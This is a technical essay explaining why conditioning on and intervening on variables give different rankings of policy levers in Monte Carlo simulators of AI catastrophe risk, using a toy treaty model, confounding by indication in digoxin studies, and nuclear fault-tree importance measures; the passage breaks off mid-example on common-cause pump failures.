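# Conditioning versus intervening when ranking levers in a simulator of AI risk

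## Two questions to ask a risk simulator

A risk simulator is a computer program that draws random inputs and computes from them whether a catastrophe follows, or how likely one is. Modellers usually use the Monte Carlo method, in which they run the program many thousands of times, with new random draws each time, and estimate the risk as the share of runs that end in catastrophe. Security analysts estimate losses from cyberattacks this way, and researchers have begun to build similar models of the harm that advanced AI could do.

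Suppose the program includes a treaty that slows AI development, and governments sign it in some runs but not in others. The modeller can ask how often catastrophe follows in the runs where governments happened to sign, and answer by counting how many of those runs end in catastrophe. This is conditioning, and statisticians write the result as P(C | T=1), the probability of catastrophe C given the treaty T. The modeller can also ask how often catastrophe follows when governments sign in every run, which requires changing the program to make signing certain and then running a fresh batch. This is forcing, and the result is written P(C | do(T=1)). The two answers can differ enough to reverse a ranking of policies, typically because something else in the program, such as an alarming accident, affects both the treaty and the outcome. A government deciding whether to sign needs the forced answer,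 because forcing imitates the act of signing.

People who work on AI risk want rankings because they have to choose between precautions. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for prioritising mitigations or comparing policies. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Jackson and colleagues add that a model meant to show which mitigations work best has to capture the causal pathways through which interventions reduce risk. A ranking may also be more reliable than the damage estimates behind it. Two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still agree that one intervention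 beats another, which Jackson and colleagues count as a good sign. It is a weaker sign if both models ranked the interventions by conditioning, because they may agree only because they share a mistake.

### The program as a causal model

A very small risk simulator might look like this:

```
def run(seed):
    u_H, u_A, u_T, u_C = independent_draws(seed)
    H = u_H                  # how hard alignment is
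    A = f_A(H, u_A)          # does a public alarm occur?
    T = f_T(A, u_T)          # do governments sign a treaty?
    C = f_C(H, T, u_C)       # does catastrophe follow?
    return H, A, T, C
```

Each line that sets a variable is a mechanism, which computes the variable from its causes and a random draw of its own. For instance, the treaty's mechanism uses whether an alarm occurred and a draw that represents everything else that might influence governments. The lines have a fixed order, and no line uses a variable that a later line sets.

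Statisticians and computer scientists call an object of this kind a structural causal model. Galhotra and Halpern give the standard definition in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, which have a probability distribution, and equations determine the endogenous variables, one equation for each. If the variables can be ordered so that none influences an earlier one, each setting of the exogenous variables yields exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the equations in that order. In the program above, the draws are the exogenous variables (H included, since its line only copies a draw), and running it solves the equations from top to bottom. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) likewise describes a structural causal model as, in effect, a program that generates a distribution from independent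 noise through a sequence of instructions.

A simulator that steps through calendar years has the same form, although its variables seem to influence one another in circles. An alarm in 2029 may lead to a treaty in 2030, which may make an alarm in 2031 less likely. If each variable is labelled with its year, the circle becomes a long, ordered list of mechanisms.

The order of the lines affects how the program responds to an intervention, even though a table of its runs may not show this. A second program could draw the treaty first and then the alarm, with probabilities chosen so that its table of runs looks just like the first program's. But if the modeller forces an alarm, the first program yields more treaties and the second does not. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) treats this point formally. A simulation program gives a probability distribution over its variables,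 and a definition of intervention gives it a causal reading. So a modeller who writes the treaty line below the alarm line, and makes it depend on the alarm, has claimed that alarms affect treaties, intentionally or not.

### Filtering runs and overwriting a line

Conditioning works on finished runs:

```
runs = [run(seed) for seed in 1..N]
kept = [r for r in runs if r.T == 1]
risk_conditioned = average(r.C for r in kept)
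```

Forcing works on the program:

```
def run_forced(seed, t):
    u_H, u_A, u_T, u_C = independent_draws(seed)
    H = u_H
    A = f_A(H, u_A)
    T = t                    # the only line that changes
    C = f_C(H, T, u_C)
    return H, A, T, C

risk_forced = average(run_forced(seed, 1).C for seed in 1..N)
```

The overwriting has to happen inside the program, before the later lines execute. If an analyst changes every entry in the treaty column of a finished table to 1, the catastrophe column still holds the values it took under the old treaties. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) treats an intervention as an operation on a program's code. These operations can be combined. Forcing the treaty and then forcing a research programme amounts to one larger edit, so a modeller can test a package of policies in the same way as a single policy.

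Fixing a variable at a constant is the crudest kind of edit. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls only this a "hard intervention", and defines interventions in general as replacing one or more mechanisms with modified ones. The wider definition suits many real policies. For example, a diplomatic campaign cannot guarantee signature, but it might make signature more likely after an alarm. The modeller can represent the campaign by rewriting f_T to raise that probability.

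The difference between the two operations shows up clearly in the algebra. When the draws are independent of one another, the probability of any complete run is a product with one factor per mechanism, where each factor is the probability of a variable's value given its causes. Forcing deletes one factor and leaves the others alone. The resulting formula is the truncated factorisation. For variables V_1 to V_n, with pa_i standing for the values of the causes of V_i, it reads:

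```
P(v_1, ..., v_n | do(V_k = x))
    = product over all i except k of P(v_i | pa_i)    if v_k = x
    = 0                                               otherwise
```

The zero on the last line, as *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) sets it out, covers every run in which the forced variable has some other value, since the edited program can never produce one. For the treaty program, forcing gives

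```
P(h, a, c | do(T=1)) = P(h) · P(a | h) · P(c | h, T=1)
```

while conditioning, by the ordinary definition of conditional probability, gives

```
P(h, a, c | T=1) = P(h) · P(a | h) · P(c | h, T=1) · P(T=1 | a) / P(T=1)
```

The second expression is the first multiplied by the probability of a treaty in a run with this alarm history, divided by the overall probability of a treaty. Conditioning therefore gives extra weight to runs whose history made a treaty more likely, so the result also reflects whatever else is typical of those runs. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the two operations give different results when a common cause drives both variables.

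The ratio also shows when filtering and forcing give the same answer. If nothing in the program influences the treaty, T depends only on its own draw, so P(T=1 | a) equals P(T=1) and the ratio is 1. Many AI risk models meet this condition by default because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, most assume that their parameters are independent. The two answers can differ once someone makes the model more realistic by letting the treaty respond to events.

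The idea of answering policy questions by editing an equation comes from economics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo considered a government that holds national income at a chosen level. He added government spending as an adjustable term to the equation that determined income and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold instead "wiped out" the equation for the controlled variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned that deletion into the do-operator and built a calculus on it. Pearl recounts this history in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014) and warns that a policy meant to change one variable may have side effects on others. A modeller who forces only that variable is then answering the wrong question, an error Pearl calls "query misspecification" and considers no less serious than a faulty model. In a simulator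 of AI risk, if a treaty would also drive some AI development into secrecy, the modeller has to overwrite the mechanism for secrecy along with the one for the treaty.

The toy program also assumes that a treaty protects equally well whether or not a public alarm came before it, because its catastrophe line depends on H and T but not A. Someone who thinks a treaty signed in calm times would be poorly enforced should add A to the causes of C. Otherwise, forcing will overstate the treaty's benefit.

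### What owning the code changes

Most writing on causal inference deals with a harder situation, in which an epidemiologist or economist has data from the world but cannot see the mechanisms that produced it. The central question is then identification, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes as whether the observed distribution and an assumed causal diagram together uniquely determine the interventional distribution. Often they do not. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a common cause is unobserved, models with different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations but predict different effects for an intervention.

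The owner of a risk simulator does not have this problem. Every mechanism is in the code and every common cause is a variable that the program can print, so the modeller can compute both answers as precisely as computing time allows. For a risk near 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.3 percentage points after 10,000 runs and 0.03 after a million. Conditioning converges more slowly because it discards data. If governments sign in 5% of runs, 10,000 runs leave 500 to count, and the standard error rises to about 1.3 points. More runs reduce that error, but the filtered estimate still converges to P(C | T=1) rather than P(C | do(T=1)). Narrow error bars may therefore reassure an analyst who has chosen the wrong question, because they measure only sampling noise.

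A modeller who owns the code can also make comparisons easily, by running the program twice with the same seed, once with the treaty forced on and once with it forced off, so that the runs differ only in what the treaty changes. *CAMO* (2026), a framework for finding causes in simulated societies of language-model agents, starts paired runs from the same state with shared random seeds, holds every other component fixed and clamps the one variable under study. Each mechanism needs its own stream of random numbers. If all mechanisms shared one stream, deleting the treaty's draw would shift every later draw, and the runs would differ in more than the treaty's effects.

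The result of forcing a variable is a fact about the simulator. *CAMO* describes its results as simulator-specific causal evidence, and the same limit applies to a forced treaty. If f_C is badly wrong about what treaties do, the result will be a very precise calculation of that error's consequences. Forcing is still the right operation for a decision, and a critic can at least see which line to dispute.

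### Levers, chance events and uncertain parameters

A simulator can force any variable to a chosen value, including variables that nobody could change in reality. The modeller therefore needs to sort the variables before ranking them for decision-makers. A lever is a variable or mechanism that some actor could change on purpose, such as a treaty or a safety-research programme. An uncertain parameter is a quantity that the modeller doesn't know and nobody can set, such as how hard alignment is. Chance events like the public alarm fall between the two. They may or may not happen in a given run, and nobody chooses them.

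Decision analysts have long separated what decision-makers can control from what they can't. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, sorts the parts of a global sustainability model into policy levers, exogenous uncertainties, measures of success and the relationships that connect them, which are contained in the simulation code. The first version of the model had a single lever, a pollution tax. Economic growth rates and the resilience of the environment were classed as uncertainties, which the study defines as factors outside the decision-makers' control. Galhotra and Halpern make a similar distinction in their mathematics. Exogenous variables, such as the weather in a model of farming, can sometimes be observed but never intervened on. Later in the paper, they do allow interventions on exogenous variables for technical convenience, and concede that this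 is somewhat inconsistent.

In the treaty program, forcing H to a low value and filtering for runs with low H give the same number, because H has no causes in the program. The modeller can use that number to see how much safer the world would be if alignment turned out to be easy, and so whether it is worth trying to find out. But a ministry cannot make alignment easy, so a table that ranks H above the treaty as the more "important" input does not show the ministry what it could do.

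Whether a variable is a lever or a chance event also depends on who is asking. The treaty is a lever for a coalition of governments but closer to a chance event for a small AI company. The alarm is a chance event, but a government that required companies to report accidents would make it more likely that a near-disaster became public, so f_A is a lever for that government even though A is not.

### Why analysts filter anyway

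Filtering is tempting because the runs already exist. A modeller who has generated a million runs has a table with one row per run and one column per variable, and can filter it on any column within seconds. Forcing ten levers on and then off takes twenty new batches, each of which may need its own edit to the code, and an analyst may have only the table and not the code. Filtering also produces figures for "risk with treaty" and "risk without treaty", which look just like the answer to a policy question.

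The analyst can sometimes compute the forced answer from the saved table. The two formulas above differ only by a known ratio. To cancel it, the analyst divides the outcome of each treaty run by P(T=1 | a), the probability the program assigned to a treaty in that run, then averages over all N runs, counting those without a treaty as zero. The table must record the alarm, the modeller must be able to state the probabilities in f_T, and there must be some chance of a treaty under every alarm history. If governments almost never sign without an alarm, a few runs will determine most of the average, and rerunning the simulator is safer.

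Many questions call for a filter. A forecaster who has just read that governments signed, and wants to know how worried to be, should condition on the signature, because the news is also evidence about the alarm and about H. Filters are also good for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a water agency in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. They ran a model of the plan under 200 sets of assumptions, and it missed its cost goal in about 120 of them. A statistical search of the saved runs, covering six uncertain parameters, traced the failures to three that did damage only in combination: less rain, less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected. The plan was not a random variable in those runs, so they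 could not compare plans by filtering and instead went back to the model and ran the alternatives. Letting the agency review its plan every five years and correct it when shortages loomed cut the failures from about 120 to about 30.

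## Confounding in a simulator where a treaty follows an alarm

The treaty program is easy to check by hand once it has a few numbers in it. The numbers here are made up for illustration, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Alignment is hard in half of the runs (D=1) and easy in the rest. An alarming incident W occurs with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. Governments then sign a treaty T with probability 0.6 if there has been an incident and 0.1 if there hasn't. A coin toss decides whether a safety-research programme S gets its funding. The risk of catastrophe depends on the difficulty of alignment and on the treaty:

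| | No treaty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Alignment easy | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The research programme, where it exists, multiplies the risk by 0.8. As code:

```
def run(seed):
    u_D, u_W, u_T, u_S, u_C = independent_draws(seed)
    D = u_D < 0.5                      # is alignment hard?
    W = u_W < (0.8 if D else 0.2)      # alarming incident?
    T = u_T < (0.6 if W else 0.1)      # treaty?
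    S = u_S < 0.5                      # research programme?
    risk = risk_table[D, T]
    if S: risk = 0.8 * risk
    C = u_C < risk                     # catastrophe?
    return D, W, T, S, C
```

The treaty cuts the risk by 40% whether alignment is hard or easy, and the programme cuts it by 20%, so anyone who reads the code would expect the treaty to rank higher.

### Two rankings from one program

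To condition on the treaty, we first need to know which runs have one. If alignment is hard, governments sign with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If it is easy, they sign with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Hard and easy runs are equally common, so 35% of all runs have a treaty. Bayes' rule then gives the share of hard runs in each group:

```
P(D=1 | T=1) = 0.5 × 0.50 / 0.35 = 0.714
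P(D=1 | T=0) = 0.5 × 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.385
```

The programme depends on nothing but its coin toss, so on average it multiplies the risk by 0.9 in both groups. The filtered risks are therefore

```
P(C | T=1) = 0.9 × (0.714 × 0.30 + 0.286 × 0.03) = 0.201
P(C | T=0) = 0.9 × (0.385 × 0.50 + 0.615 × 0.05) = 0.201
```

Forcing replaces the treaty's line with a constant. Alignment is then hard in half of the runs whichever constant the modeller picks:

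```
P(C | do(T=1)) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.1485
P(C | do(T=0)) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.2475
```

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer for the programme, because nothing else in the simulator influences the coin flip that determines whether it happens. The average risk is 22.3% without the programme and four-fifths of that, 17.8%, with it.

| Lever | Risk without and with it, filtering | Reduction | Risk without and with it, forcing | Reduction |
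|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 20.1%, 20.1% | 0.0 points | 24.8%, 14.9% | 9.9 points |
| Research programme | 22.3%, 17.8% | 4.5 points | 22.3%, 17.8% | 4.5 points |

Filtering puts the programme first and makes the treaty look worthless. Forcing puts the treaty first, with more than twice the programme's effect.

The treaty looks worthless because governments tend to sign it in runs that were already dangerous. Alignment is hard in 71% of treaty runs and in 38% of the others. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the lever and the outcome. It raises the risk directly, and it also makes the incident that leads to a treaty more likely. The treaty lowers the risk, but the uneven split of hard runs happens to cancel that benefit. It raises the risk among treaty runs from 14.9% to 20.1% and lowers the risk among the other runs from 24.8% to 20.1%.

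The cancellation depends on the chosen probabilities, and slightly different ones can make the treaty look dangerous. Suppose governments respond more sharply to events, signing with probability 0.9 after an incident and 0.05 without one. Catastrophe then follows in 21.4% of runs with a treaty and 14.9% of runs without. The catastrophe rates when the treaty is forced on or off do not change, because forcing overrides the signing rule, which is the only part of the simulator that changed.

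### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug to patients who seem to need it, and those patients are sicker than average, so the drug appears to do harm. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a scoping review of 117 articles about bias in drug studies, found that confounding by indication was the most frequently named kind of confounding.

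The heart drug digoxin is a well-documented case of confounding. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies with more than 620,000 patients. In studies that simply compared users with non-users, the risk ratio for death was 1.76, meaning users died 76% more often. But the users were also older, more often diabetic and more likely to have heart failure. The ratio was 1.61 in studies that adjusted statistically for such differences, and 1.18 in studies that matched users with similar non-users. In the seven trials that assigned the drug at random, it was 0.99, or no effect on mortality. In the largest of those trials, *Digoxin Revisited* reports, 34.8% of patients on digoxin died, against 35.1% of those on placebo. The apparent harm shrank as the groups being compared became more alike, but the steps between the ratios don't measure exactly how much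 confounding each method removes, because the four ratios pool different sets of studies and all seven trials enrolled only heart-failure patients.

*Trials are best, ignore the rest* (Cole and Francis, 2015) calls the link between digoxin and death "true but misleading". The same description fits the 20.1% in the treaty simulator. Digoxin users did die more often, and catastrophe does follow a treaty as often as it follows the lack of one. A randomised trial avoids the problem by letting chance, rather than a doctor's judgement, decide who receives the drug. The simulator's research programme is in effect a randomised trial built into the code, so filtering gives the right answer for it.

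### Recovering the forced answer from saved runs

Besides reweighting the saved runs, an analyst can find the treaty's effect by comparing like with like. One way is to split the runs by whether an incident occurred, compute the risk with and without a treaty in each part, and then average the parts. Splitting by the difficulty of alignment works too:

| Runs | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 22.1% | 36.9% |
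| No incident | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| Average over incident and no incident | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| Alignment hard | 27.0% | 45.0% |
| Alignment easy | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Average over hard and easy | 14.9% | 24.8% |

Both averages match the forced result. They are plain averages only because incidents occur in half of all runs and alignment is hard in half of them. In general each part has to count in proportion to its share of all runs. This is the whole difference between the adjusted figure and the filtered one:

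```
adjusted:  sum over w of P(C | T=t, W=w) · P(W=w)
filtered:  sum over w of P(C | T=t, W=w) · P(W=w | T=t)
```

The two sums contain the same risks. The filter weights them by the share of treaty runs with an incident (86%), and the adjustment weights them by the share of all runs with an incident (50%).

Judea Pearl named this method back-door adjustment. In a diagram of the program, arrows run from D to W, from W to T, and from both D and T to C. The arrow from T to C represents the treaty's real effect. The misleading association comes from the back-door path, which starts with the arrow into T and runs back through W and D to C. Holding either W or D fixed blocks that path.

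Adjusting for W is enough, even though D causes the harm, because among runs with the same incident history, governments decide by their own random draw, which has nothing to do with alignment. This matters outside simulators because newspapers report incidents, but nobody can look up how hard alignment is. If scientists privately warned governments that alignment was hard, they would open a second back-door path that bypasses the incident. Adjusting for W would then no longer be enough, although adjusting for D still would be.

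The adjustment also needs an accurate record. Suppose the table lacks both W and D but has a column for press coverage, which agrees with W in 80% of runs and is wrong at random in the rest. Averaging within levels of press coverage gives an estimated reduction of 2.7 points from the treaty, when the true figure is 9.9. Digoxin researchers face a similar problem, because medical records capture severity only roughly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, excluded observational studies because they doubted that any adjustment could fully remove the effect of severity. In six randomised trials of digoxin and the related drug digitoxin, they found no significant difference in mortality. A simulator's owner can avoid the problem by printing the exact value of W.

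### Adjusting for too much

Even if adjusting for one column helps, adjusting for all of them can ruin the estimate, because some columns record consequences of the treaty.

Suppose the treaty works only by making the leading AI companies slow down. They slow down in 90% of runs with a treaty and 10% of runs without one. If alignment is hard and there is no research programme, the risk is 27.5% after a slowdown and 52.5% otherwise. If alignment is easy, the risks are a tenth as large. Averaging over slowdowns gives back the original table of risks, so forcing the treaty still cuts the risk by 9.9 points. But an analyst who compares runs that match on both difficulty and slowdown will find that the treaty makes no difference, because the comparison holds fixed the only thing through which the treaty works.

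Adjusting for a consequence of the treaty can mislead even when that consequence has no effect on catastrophe. If a coin toss decides the treaty, a plain filter gives the right answer. But a second incident, harmless in itself, may occur later in the run. Without a treaty, its probability is 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and a treaty halves both probabilities. Among quiet runs, where no second incident occurred, alignment is hard in 20% of those without a treaty and 40% of those with one. The share is higher with a treaty because the treaty suppresses incidents, which makes quiet weaker evidence that alignment is easy. As a result, catastrophe follows in 12.4% of quiet runs with a treaty and 12.6% of those without one, as if the treaty did almost nothing. An analyst who averages over quiet and eventful runs in proportion to their numbers will credit the treaty with 5.6 points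 instead of 9.9.

Someone with access to the code can avoid both errors. A variable that the program sets before the line that sets the treaty cannot be a consequence of the treaty. The simplest safe choice is to adjust for exactly the variables that the treaty's line reads, here only W. This works if the random draws are independent of one another.

### Starting from the catastrophes

Analysts also filter in the other direction. They collect the runs that ended in catastrophe and look for what those runs have in common, much as an accident investigator would. In the treaty simulator, 35% of the catastrophic runs have a treaty, and so do 35% of all runs. The treaty again appears irrelevant, and Bayes' rule shows why:

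```
P(T=1 | C) / P(T=1) = P(C | T=1) / P(C)
```

If treaty runs are as risky as the average run, treaties are as common among catastrophes as in other runs. The reverse filter, which selects catastrophes and checks how common treaties are among them, therefore measures the same association as the first comparison and has the same confounding.

The reverse filter gives the wrong sign for the incident's effect. Incidents occur in 70% of catastrophic runs but only 50% of all runs, so an investigator might well recommend preventing them or keeping them quiet. But forcing an incident to occur lowers the risk from 23.8% to 18.8%, because in this program an incident does no damage and prompts governments to sign the treaty. Real incidents can do damage, and a modeller who wants to include that would need to add an arrow from W to C.

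Scenario discovery is a more systematic version of this search. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, describes it as finding areas of interest in simulation data, such as the conditions under which a system becomes unstable. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) names two traditional algorithms. Studies have generally found one of them, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), more useful for policy analysis. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It then repeatedly removes a small slice of the data at the edge of some variable's range, choosing slices to raise the share of bad runs in what is left. The result is a short, readable list of conditions.

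On the treaty simulator, such a search would probably find hard alignment first. Alignment is hard in half of the runs, which include 90% of the catastrophes, and 36% of these runs end in catastrophe. Adding "no treaty" as a second condition raises that share to 45%, but the runs that meet both conditions include only 56% of the catastrophes. A search over combinations can therefore rediscover the treaty's value, because the second step compares runs in which alignment is equally hard. This works only if the table records difficulty, or at least the incident. If the table had columns only for the treaty and the research programme, the search would never find that the treaty helps.

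The people who developed scenario discovery for policy work mostly avoid this confounding by never letting the simulator choose the policy, as in the study of the Californian water plan. Lempert and colleagues describe a second case, federal terrorism insurance, which the US Congress was deciding whether to renew in 2007. The researchers ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters and compared the cost to taxpayers with and without the programme. Two parameters did most to separate the cases where the programme saved money from the rest: the likelihood of a very large attack, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to compensate afterwards. The researchers set the policy themselves and searched only over the parameters. Running PRIM on a simulator that generates its own treaties looks similar, but it mixes the comparison between policies with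 the search over parameters.

Faster algorithms don't remove this confounding. Arzamasov trains a statistical model on a limited number of runs and uses it to label many more for PRIM, which reduces the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. But changing the features that bad runs have in common still wouldn't necessarily prevent the bad outcomes.

### Pairing runs with common random numbers

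Forcing needs fresh runs, and its estimates carry sampling noise. Suppose the modeller makes 10,000 runs with the treaty forced on and another 10,000, with new random draws, with it forced off. The standard error of the difference is

```
sqrt( (0.1485 × 0.8515 + 0.2475 × 0.7525) / 10,000 ) = 0.0056
```

or about 0.56 percentage points. That is small next to an effect of 9.9 points, but it would swamp the difference between two similar levers.

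Using the same random draws in both arms reduces the noise at no extra cost. Modellers call the technique common random numbers, and it goes back to Monte Carlo work in the 1950s, according to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. The variance of a difference between two outcomes X and Y is

```
Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)
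```

The covariance is zero when the arms use separate draws. Sharing the draws makes it positive, because a run that goes badly in one arm then tends to go badly in the other, and this reduces the variance.

In the treaty simulator, both runs of a pair have the same difficulty, the same programme and the same final draw u_C. Take a pair where alignment is hard and there is no programme. If u_C is below 0.30, catastrophe follows with or without the treaty. If it is 0.50 or more, catastrophe follows in neither run. Only a draw between 0.30 and 0.50 makes the two runs differ. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same three bands for infections in a vaccine model and call the middle one preventable. Across all pairs, 14.9% end in catastrophe either way, 9.9% are preventable and 75.2% are safe either way. The difference within a pair is therefore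 1 in 9.9% of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard error of

```
sqrt( 0.099 × 0.901 / 10,000 ) = 0.0030
```

or about 0.30 points. Independent runs would need about 35,000 per arm to match that. The modeller can do better still by recording the computed risk in each run instead of drawing a catastrophe from it, which brings the standard error down to about 0.08 points.

Any count of the catastrophes a treaty would have prevented depends on an assumption about the draw u_C. The program uses the same draw with or without a treaty, so a treaty can prevent a catastrophe but never cause one. A different program could use a separate draw for each case. With hard alignment and no programme, the treaty would then prevent a catastrophe in 35% of pairs and cause one in 15%. The average effect would still be 20 percentage points, and no one could distinguish the two programs from a table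 of runs. Galhotra and Halpern show that the probability tables of a causal network generally determine only a range of answers to such counterfactual questions. They obtain a single answer by assuming that outcomes under different settings of the causes are independent, as in the program with separate draws, and they warn that this assumption fails when a hidden factor affects the outcome under every setting. A ranking of levers needs only the average effects, so it doesn't depend on how the draws are made.

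Runs with and without the treaty may not have matching draws, even if they use the same seed and a separate stream for each mechanism. Suppose a larger simulator draws a severity for every incident, and a treaty prevents the first incident of 2031. The next incident then gets the severity drawn for the first, and each later incident gets the severity meant for the one before it. Buffalo and colleagues object to separate streams for this reason. They recommend computing each draw directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "severity, company 3, March 2031", so that other events can't change it.

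They also describe a simple check, comparing the baseline with a placebo. In the treaty simulator, the placebo would be a treaty that uses up random draws but has no other effect. If any outcome changes, the random draws no longer match between the two runs, although unchanged outcomes don't prove that the draws match.

Slipped draws do not bias the average effect, because each arm is still a valid sample on its own. They do make the results less precise, and sometimes implausible. Klein and colleagues note that noise can make a purely beneficial intervention, such as a vaccine, appear to increase disease. They gave every type of decision its own stream of random numbers, reset the streams at each time step and assigned each simulated person a fixed place in them. In some applications this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

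To label events, the modeller must decide which events count as the same in two worlds. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees one health worker in the baseline and another under the intervention. The modeller can attach the luck of infection to the appointment or to the pair of people, and both choices are coherent. The same choice arises in a simulator of AI risk if a treaty changes which company is in the lead. The modeller could attach the luck in training the most advanced model of 2031 to that year's frontier or to the company that trains the model. The choice affects which individual runs a treaty appears to save and how much noise the pairing removes, but not the average effect.

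## Nuclear fault trees and the difference between a failed pump and one switched off

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident with fault trees, which break a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. The accident at the top of the tree is the top event, and the failures at the bottom, such as a pump that doesn't start, are basic events. Gates connect them. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. Take a cooling system with one valve and two pumps, where either pump is enough:

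```
cooling lost = valve stuck OR (pump A down AND pump B down)
```

Suppose that the valve sticks with probability 0.00002, that each pump is down with probability 0.01, and that all three are independent. (The numbers are made up.) Both pumps are then down with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the top event has probability

```
1 − (1 − 0.00002) × (1 − 0.0001) = 0.00012
```

For larger trees, engineers list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. In this example, they are the valve alone and the two pumps together. If failures are rare, adding the probabilities of the cut sets gives approximately the probability of the top event.

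In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees, together with event trees, which follow an accident forwards from its first event. Touzet and colleagues adapt both kinds of tree to AI scenarios. Most of them work at SaferAI, which also builds its own models of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues also take inspiration from the 1975 study, but warn that the method depends on analysts identifying most failure modes in advance. That is much harder for AI systems that work in open-ended settings and make errors that are difficult to notice.

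A fault tree is also a small causal model. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) turn each event into a variable and each gate into the equation that sets it, so an analyst can force any event to occur or not occur. They point out that two trees can fail under the same combinations of basic events and still differ as causal models. For example, one tree may include an intermediate gate for a real subsystem that someone could repair or disable, while the other leaves it out.

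### Four measures of importance

Engineers use importance measures to rank the components in a tree. Four are standard, although Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that the literature doesn't always define them consistently. With C for the loss of cooling and i for a component, they are:

```
Birnbaum importance     = P(C | do(i fails)) − P(C | do(i works))
Risk achievement worth  = P(C | do(i fails)) / P(C)
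Risk reduction worth    = P(C) / P(C | do(i works))
Fussell-Vesely          = P(a minimal cut set containing i occurred | C)
```

The first three measures compare forced settings. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk rises if the component is certain to be down, and risk reduction worth is the factor by which it falls if the component never fails. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC by Vesely, Davis and colleagues, recommends risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve, and risk achievement worth for finding the features that matter most to keeping risk at its present level. Birnbaum importance is the risk with the component certain to be down minus the risk with it never failing. If the basic events are independent, it is also the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the component's failure probability.

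Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that a component was involved in an accident, given that the accident happened. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a help page for reliability software, defines it as the probability that at least one cut set containing the component occurs, divided by the probability of the top event (here, the accident). This ratio is a conditional probability because a cut set can't occur without causing the top event.

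For the cooling system, the four measures give two different rankings:

| Measure | Valve | Each pump |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Risk achievement worth | 8,333 | 83.5 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 17% | 83% |

The first two rank the valve highest because nothing backs it up. The other two rank the pumps highest because the valve hardly ever sticks, so a perfect valve would prevent few accidents. An inspector deciding what to guard would choose the valve, while an engineer with money for one upgrade would spend it on a pump. Forced comparisons can therefore disagree, so a modeller has to say which change to the system the ranking is about.

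Fussell-Vesely agrees with risk reduction worth here because, when failures are rare and independent, the accidents that involved a pump are almost exactly those that a perfect pump would have prevented. It also relies on the fault tree to exclude parts that broke but did not contribute to the accident. Suppose a flood disables a ventilation fan along with both pumps. Investigators will find the fan broken, but it scores zero because it belongs to no cut set. Only counting broken parts after each accident would rank the fan alongside the pumps.

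Engineers often write all of these formulas with ordinary conditional probabilities. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does no harm in a standard fault tree, because independent basic events leave no room for a confounder. The paper also gives an example without independence, in which a self-driving car's sensors may miss an object because something blocks the view, and heavy traffic makes blocked views more common. A fault tree that treated the conditions as independent ranked blocked views third of four by Birnbaum importance. A network that included the dependence ranked them first, largely because traffic also causes misses in other ways. Conditioning on a blocked view gave a clearly different result from forcing one.

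### Two pumps with a shared cause

Real pumps often share a design, a maintenance crew and surroundings. Engineers call the failure of several redundant components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), the Reactor Safety Study already allowed for such failures and counted a common environment or an outside event as a possible cause.

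Suppose each pump still fails with probability of about 0.01, but a tenth of its failures come from a hidden fault that disables both:

```
shared = u_S < 0.001            # hidden fault in both pumps
A_down = shared or u_A < 0.009
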